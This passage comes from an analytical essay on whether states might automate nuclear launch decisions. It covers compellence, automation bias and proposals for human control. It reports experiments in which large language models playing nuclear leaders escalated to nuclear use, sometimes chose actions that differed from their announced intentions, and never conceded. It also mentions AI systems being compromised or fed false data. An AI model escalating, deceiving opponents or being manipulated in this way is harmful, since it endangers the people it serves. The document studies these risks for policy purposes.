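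The target might also avoid the trigger. An automatic device, which Schelling called a "little black box", responds to particular acts by the adversary, and according to War on the Rocks, the coercer would presumably announce them clearly. In the scenario, the trigger was missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO could have sent infantry, artillery or more weapons for the Estonians instead. Schwartz and Horowitz found that explicit nuclear threats made the public less willing to support even military action that Putin had not forbidden. That would help the coercer, but the effect comes from fear, and an experienced military staff would probably still look for actions that the trigger didn't cover.

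### The record of nuclear compellence

Past compellent threats give little reason to think that nuclear weapons help states compel their opponents. In the "Standoffs" chapter of *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) analysed 210 such threats made between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear states succeeded no more often than other states, even when they had more nuclear weapons than their opponent. For instance, China could not make Vietnam end its invasion of Cambodia in 1979, and the United States could not make Iraq leave Kuwait in 1991 without a war.

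They avoided some older databases of international crises because most of the events in them involved no coercive threat. Researchers using those databases also often counted the 1991 Gulf War as an American success. The United States won the war, but its threat had failed, since Iraq did not withdraw until coalition forces drove it out.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) argue that compellent threats are more likely to work if the challenger could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without suffering much for it. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. They can destroy a city but not occupy it, and using them would bring a huge political backlash even if the victim could not retaliate. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, adds that coercers usually want something they have already managed without. Pakistan would like all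 of Kashmir but has survived for decades without it, so a nuclear threat to get it is hard to believe.

Automation would not change either condition. A launch computer cannot occupy Kashmir, and the coercer would suffer just as much from a strike whether the computer or its leader ordered it. Automation would only stop the leader from reconsidering to avoid that harm. That might make the threat more believable, but it gives the coercer no new way to win if the target resists.

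The historical evidence is limited because governments choose when to make threats, so the ones on record are not a random sample. If weak states give way to nuclear powers before anyone makes an explicit demand, the data will miss those successes and contain mostly stubborn opponents. Sechser and Fuhrmann say their result holds after they account for this possible selection, but a statistical correction cannot recover every demand that was never made. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a discussion of their book, Dan Reiter points out that even they found two important cases in which brinkmanship seemed to influence events.

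None of the threats in the data came from an automated launch system, so the data cannot show that one would fail. They are more useful as evidence of how leaders who make threats behave. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that leaders often passed up chances to use their nuclear arsenals for bargaining, even when this might mean political defeat. They write that leaders could in principle make threats more believable by leaving something to chance, but that leaders "prefer to maintain control rather than cede it". Leaders who avoid a nuclear alert to keep control would have a much stronger reason to avoid a launch computer.

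### How a human threat can be believable

The argument for an automated threat assumes that targets will not believe a threat if a leader can still choose not to carry it out. Pauly and McDermott think this misunderstands brinkmanship. In Schelling's theory, the risk comes from something outside the leaders' control, since no rational person would choose nuclear war. Pauly and McDermott reply that leaders almost always still have a choice, even after an accident. If a warship fires by mistake, someone still has to decide whether to fire back.

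The people who decide whether to launch can create risk. A leader may panic, act out of anger or humiliation, or misread a false alarm as an attack. Subordinates with permission to use nuclear weapons may also act on their own. An adversary cannot be sure how a leader would behave under pressure, and this uncertainty gives the threat some force. Pauly and McDermott make an exception for a doomsday machine that already exists, because nobody would have a decision left to make.

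If they are right, a machine adds less to a threat than the comparison with the game of chicken suggests, because a frightened or furious leader's threat is already somewhat believable. The MPs' answers fit this, since they gave Putin a 38.5% chance of carrying out the threat himself. The public's answers fit it less well, because automation still made a clear difference to them. Compared with the MPs, many members of the public may have expected Putin to act more rationally, or had more faith that a computer would do as programmed.

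### Proof and bluffing

In the experiments, intelligence agencies confirmed that the launch system was on. The hardest part for a real coercer may be convincing its target that the system exists, that it is switched on and that nobody would stop it. Launching a test missile by computer might demonstrate the first of these but not the other two. Publishing the code would not be enough either, for the same reasons that human control is hard to verify.

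The coercer also has a reason to lie. If the threat works because the target believes the system is switched on, the coercer does best to announce it convincingly and leave it off. The coercer then gets the extra leverage without risking an unwanted launch. Since the target knows this too, it should doubt even a truthful announcement.

Schwartz and Horowitz think a leader's claim to have handed launch decisions to a computer could still be believable. Recent advances in AI make it technically plausible. A leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to take the risk, and an autocrat known to distrust his army may seem willing to rely on a machine. Announcing it publicly would put the leader's reputation at stake, since being caught in a bluff would make later claims less believable. Spies or intercepted messages might also support the claim.

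The target does not need to be certain, either. In the earlier example, it should yield if it thinks the chance of nuclear use is above 5%, and it puts the chance that the leader would launch at 3%. Suppose it also thinks there is a 10% chance that an automatic system is on and would certainly fire. The total chance is then 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 3%, or 12.7%, which is above the threshold. Even an unlikely claim could therefore work if the target had little at stake and believed that yielding would make it safe. But the same calculation applies to a bluff, so the coercer has more reason to announce a system than to build one.

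Both sides could make dangerous mistakes. Giving way to a bluff encourages the coercer to try again, but calling it may leave the coercer wanting a real system for the next crisis. The worst mistake would be to dismiss a true claim as a bluff. NATO would then send up its aircraft believing that Putin could still be persuaded to hold back, when he had already handed the decision to a computer.

### Compellence and the refusal to automate

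Compellence explains only a small part of why states have refused to automate launch. The documents on Furtherance and the testimony about Perimeter concern retaliation after an attack, and there is little evidence that leaders considered automation as a tool of coercion and rejected it. Perimeter was secret, so it could not have frightened anyone into concessions. Still, nuclear compellence has a poor record, so most states have had little to gain from automating such threats. A more direct reason is that leaders are reluctant to give up control in a crisis, which fits Singer's view that they want to keep the decision for themselves.

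The temptation to automate a nuclear threat is probably greatest for a state that has seized territory and is about to lose it in a conventional war. It would be demanding only that others stay out, which is the easier kind of demand, and its leader might see defeat as almost as bad as nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that NATO rehearse its response to such a threat in wargames, and that states announce in advance that they would punish anyone found building an automated launch system, for instance with economic sanctions. Sanctions might deter a government considering the idea in peacetime, but they would matter much less to a leader who expected to lose power, and perhaps his life, if the army retreated.

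## Would more capable AI end the refusal or make it empty?

A leader on the edge of defeat might automate a nuclear threat with whatever computers he had. Governments under less pressure can treat the faults of today's AI as a reason to wait, but engineers may one day fix those faults. States might then hand over the launch decision because they thought a machine was good enough. Or they might keep a person in charge but let software do so much of the work beforehand that the person had little left to decide.

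### Which objections depend on today's technology

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) base their case almost entirely on technical faults. They write that current AI can confidently invent information, that nobody can fully trace how it reaches a conclusion, that attackers can compromise it, and that its outputs may not match its users' goals. They accept that engineers may eventually solve these problems, though new ones could appear.

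Jack Shanahan is a retired US Air Force general who once led Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) considers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He expects AI to match or exceed people at more and more national security work, but still insists on moral grounds that launching nuclear weapons must remain a human responsibility.

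| Reason to refuse | Could more capable AI remove it? | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Software misreads data or invents threats | Largely, but proving it would be hard | Saltini and Pan; Shanahan |
| An adversary feeds the system false data | Partly, since the adversary's tools would improve too | Saltini and Pan; Shanahan |
| Nobody has data from a nuclear war | Only if the system could reason well about events unlike any it had learned from | Horowitz and colleagues |
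| Leaders want to choose a response at the time | Partly | The National Security Council in 1948 |
| Leaders want to keep the power | No | Singer |
| A person should answer for the decision | No | Shanahan |

A very capable system might not need records of past nuclear wars to recognize a false alarm, since Petrov did so without them in 1983. But before switching it on, a government would have to know that the system would reason as well as he did. Real alarms are too rare to test this, so the system might stop making errors long before anyone could show that it had.

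Leaders' wish to decide at the time also has a partly technical basis. In 1948 the National Security Council objected to deciding in advance, before anyone knew what a war would look like. An AI that assessed the situation as it arose would answer some of that objection, because nobody would have to write fixed rules. But the leader would still be handing the decision to something else, much as in predelegation to a general.

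Shanahan's moral argument includes a technical prediction that machines cannot replicate human qualities such as causal reasoning, common sense and contextual understanding. If he is wrong about those, his claim about responsibility would be unaffected, since it does not depend on how well a machine performs.

More capable AI would put the most pressure on states that refuse to delegate launch decisions mainly because they fear mistakes, as the Soviet Union may have done with Perimeter.

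### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

The best-known experiment on how AI would handle a nuclear crisis comes from King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

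The games used seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a race for minerals and a feared first strike. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for 40. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Both sides moved at the same time. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by accident.

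Payne uses the widely quoted figure of 95%, or 20 of the 21 games, for two different counts. In one passage, it is the share of games in which both sides used nuclear signalling, which could mean only announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In another, it is the share in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning weapons aimed at military targets in the disputed area.

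The second count may include some games without a nuclear explosion. Payne gave every action a number, which the models could not see, and counted any action numbered 450 or higher as tactical use. But two of those actions, numbered 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities. He mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat although no one had used a nuclear weapon.

The 95% also counts games rather than decisions. The models made about 650 choices across the 21 games. They chose an action of 450 or more 28 times before the final turn, and at most 42 more times on final turns. Such actions therefore made up about 4% to 11% of all choices, although nearly every game included one.

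All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a less extreme action it had chosen, although some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice. Claude often threatened cities but never attacked them. None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or retreating, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 changed most under time pressure. It crossed the 450 line in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight of its games with a deadline. Payne suspects that safety training gave it a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute limit, but he had no access to the details of that training. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

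The rules encouraged escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. The game treated all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn, whereas a real country with submarines at sea could retaliate later. But the rules do not fully explain the models' behaviour, since two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

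### Other experiments and human players

A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found a much lower rate of nuclear use. It tested eight LLMs, including GPT-5.2, on 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. About half the scenarios concerned escalation, and the rest arms control or the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

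In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. These models answered one question at a time and could choose "no escalation" without losing a game. The models in Payne's study had many turns in which to use nuclear weapons, so the gap between his 95% and this 2% comes largely from differences in what the two studies counted and rewarded.

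Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. A model whose answers change when the same question is repeated is a poor basis for a launch decision. The models recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

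*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar instability in an older experiment, in which five LLMs ran eight simulated countries. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in it.

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games or answer the same questions, so neither study shows whether LLMs are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne reports that the LLMs were significantly more aggressive, but Jensen and colleagues note that the game had no nuclear options. The human players in Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer's wargames faced different rules, so those games cannot be used for the comparison either.

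### What a simulated leader can show

These experiments show that an LLM can look cautious in one setting and reckless in another, so a government thinking of using one as an adviser should test it under deadlines, with different countries and many times over. The results are less relevant to a purpose-built launch system like Lowther and McGiffin's, which would only pick from responses approved in advance. Payne's models had to run an entire crisis, and could bluff, bargain and change their aims during it.

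A simulated leader also has no office to lose and no family in the capital. More importantly, none of the models had to decide whether to hand over its own authority, as a real leader would. The experiments can therefore give leaders reasons to refuse or accept a particular machine, but they cannot show what those leaders would do.

### How a human decision could become a formality

A state could keep its promise of human control and still leave its leader with very little to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on assessments written by AI, or if AI has sped up events so much that leaders need AI to keep up.

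Suppose sensors and spies produce 200 reports during a crisis. Software selects the six it rates as most serious, ranks a large retaliatory strike first among three options, and gives the president four minutes to decide. If the president approves the strike, a person has made the decision, as the national pledges require. But the president never saw the other 194 reports, did not know a fourth option existed, and had no time to ask whether the four-minute limit was real.

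Shanahan worries that leaders may not know that AI has influenced them. An analyst might use a chatbot for a report unrelated to nuclear weapons, and someone else might later use that report in nuclear planning. In a crisis, he writes, there may be no time to find out how AI shaped the intelligence.

A sceptic can answer that presidents have always depended on what other people select for them, such as the prepared strike plans in the nuclear football. AI could give a president more choice, for instance by producing a smaller strike plan in minutes or finding evidence that the staff had missed.

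The problem is older than AI, as the sceptic says, but a president can ask an officer why a report is missing, and officers from different services may disagree. If all the services used the same software, they could make the same mistake and seem to confirm one another. Human control therefore depends less on how capable the software is than on whether leaders can see what it left out, get a second opinion that does not rely on it, and take longer to decide than it recommends.

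### Do people check what the machine tells them?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In 2003, operators of American Patriot missiles relied on automated settings that misidentified aircraft, and two accidents killed three people. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its output and shot the airliner down.

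*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2023) tested these tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers varied how much testing or training the adviser was said to have had, and asked participants about their knowledge and experience of AI.

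People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand a subject. Many senior officials may belong to the middle group because they have used AI tools without learning how the tools fail.

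A newer experiment offers some reassurance about soldiers. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Participants identified an aircraft, then received advice and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, perhaps because West Point teaches them about both AI and high-stakes decisions.

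Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The public answered about two years before the cadets did, when many people had little experience with chatbots, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Identifying an aircraft in a 12-minute survey is also very different from judging a missile warning at three in the morning. The results are a reason to train officers, but weak evidence that trained officers would resist a machine in a nuclear crisis.

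More accurate software could make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose that software wrongly reports an attack in 1 of 1,000 tests and officers catch 90% of these mistakes. A false report then gets past them in 1 of 10,000 tests. If better software makes a tenth as many mistakes, but officers catch only 5% because they almost never see one, the rate is still about 1 in 10,000, and there is almost no human check left.

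### What nuclear forces use now

These worries are more urgent the further AI has already entered nuclear command, but officials often describe plans and working systems in similar language. According to Shanahan, General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command "will use" AI to speed up decisions, and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. A year later, the command's head called AI integral to its mission. Neither statement named a specific nuclear system.

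| American use of AI | Public status |
|---|---|
| Finding and assigning conventional targets | In use, including in the 2026 war with Iran |
| Interpreting STRATCOM's data | In use, according to its commander, who gave few details |
| Protecting NC3 from cyberattacks | Work under way in 2026 |
| Identifying missile launches for the Space Force | In development in 2024 |
| Automated launch | No publicly known plan |

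In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military technology, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative is more worried. It says AI already supports intelligence analysis, targeting and decisions across the nuclear enterprise, but it does not name specific nuclear systems. The accounts differ partly because they cover different sets of systems. A targeting tool for conventional war is outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), but its reports could still reach a president considering a nuclear strike.

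Kahn and colleagues describe how the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, gave American commanders in the war with Iran information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. Before that war, 20 people in an Army unit used it to match the work of a targeting cell of more than 2,000. Nuclear commanders who get used to such speed in conventional war might find it hard to slow down.

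The public record is much thinner outside the United States. Saltini and Pan found that other nuclear powers' official documents often describe AI as a tool to help people decide faster, usually without referring to nuclear weapons. Since most of this work would be secret, the lack of announcements is weak evidence of what Russia, China or the others have built.

### Proposals to give human control some content

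One proposal is for every nuclear-armed state to hold regular, independent "fail-safe reviews" of how its nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the next reviews to cover AI wherever it might influence a nuclear decision, including outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Reviewers with access to secret systems could find shared software or a missing human check that is hidden from outsiders.

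Such reviews would be difficult because reviewers would need to understand both advanced AI and nuclear operations, and few people do. A supplier might also change a model soon after the review. Other countries would have to take the results on trust, and a government could keep an embarrassing finding secret or ignore it. Reviews are still worthwhile for a government that wants to know its own weaknesses, and it could begin them without waiting for a treaty.

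Shanahan favours limits on particular uses of AI. He would require analysts to disclose any generative AI they use in assessments that support nuclear options. He would also put strict limits on software agents that can act on their own, if commanders use them at all, and have governments ban any use whose combined effects are too dangerous. He thinks AI could still help with warhead design or weapon security, often with clear benefits and little risk.

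A disclosure rule works only if analysts know where their information came from, but Shanahan himself expects AI to reach nuclear planning by indirect routes. Bans could also prevent the improvements in early warning that McGuire expects. Saltini and Pan object that such rules soon go out of date, are very hard to verify and may create a false sense of security.

One proposal is for states to agree instead on a maximum probability of accidental nuclear launch, for example 1 in 10 million per year, with each state deciding how to stay below it. The idea comes from reactor safety regulation. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

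To estimate the risk, engineers would draw an event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. They would multiply the yearly chance of the fault by the chance that each safeguard fails, then add up the results for all the faults they could identify. The calculation might look like this for false data about an attack, with invented numbers:

| | Separate safeguards | Both warning systems share software | Shared software and officers who trust it too much |
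|---|---|---|---|
| False data appear in a given year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The second warning system misses the error | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Officers miss it | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly risk of accidental launch | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 40,000 |

A person makes the final decision in all three arrangements, but only the first meets the proposed limit. This distinction is the best argument for the proposal, because all three would count as equally safe under a simple promise of human control.

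Nobody could directly measure the risk of an accidental launch. To be 95% confident that it was below 1 in 10 million per year, a state would need about 30 million years without one. Engineers would have to estimate each step separately, but no experiment can establish how often a frightened president would launch on false data. Adversaries would also look for ways to make several safeguards fail together, which a calculation based on random faults would miss.

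Saltini and Pan recognise much of this. They note that even reactor regulators struggle to estimate the risks from human behaviour and poor safety culture, and so still require some specific safeguards. They also think states may be unable to calculate the risk with confidence, or may find that the lowest achievable risk is still too high. They think the attempt would still be useful because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees. It seems more realistic for engineers to use event trees to compare designs and find shared weaknesses, without claiming to know the total risk.

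The proposal also leaves open whether a person must decide at all. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains its approach with the example of a skydiver, whose parachute must open above 5,000 feet whether a person or an automatic device opens it. A similar rule for nuclear weapons could allow a fully automated launch system if its estimated risk were low enough. This would satisfy someone who opposes automation only because of the risk of accidents, but not Shanahan, who thinks a person must take responsibility for a launch, however reliable the machine is.
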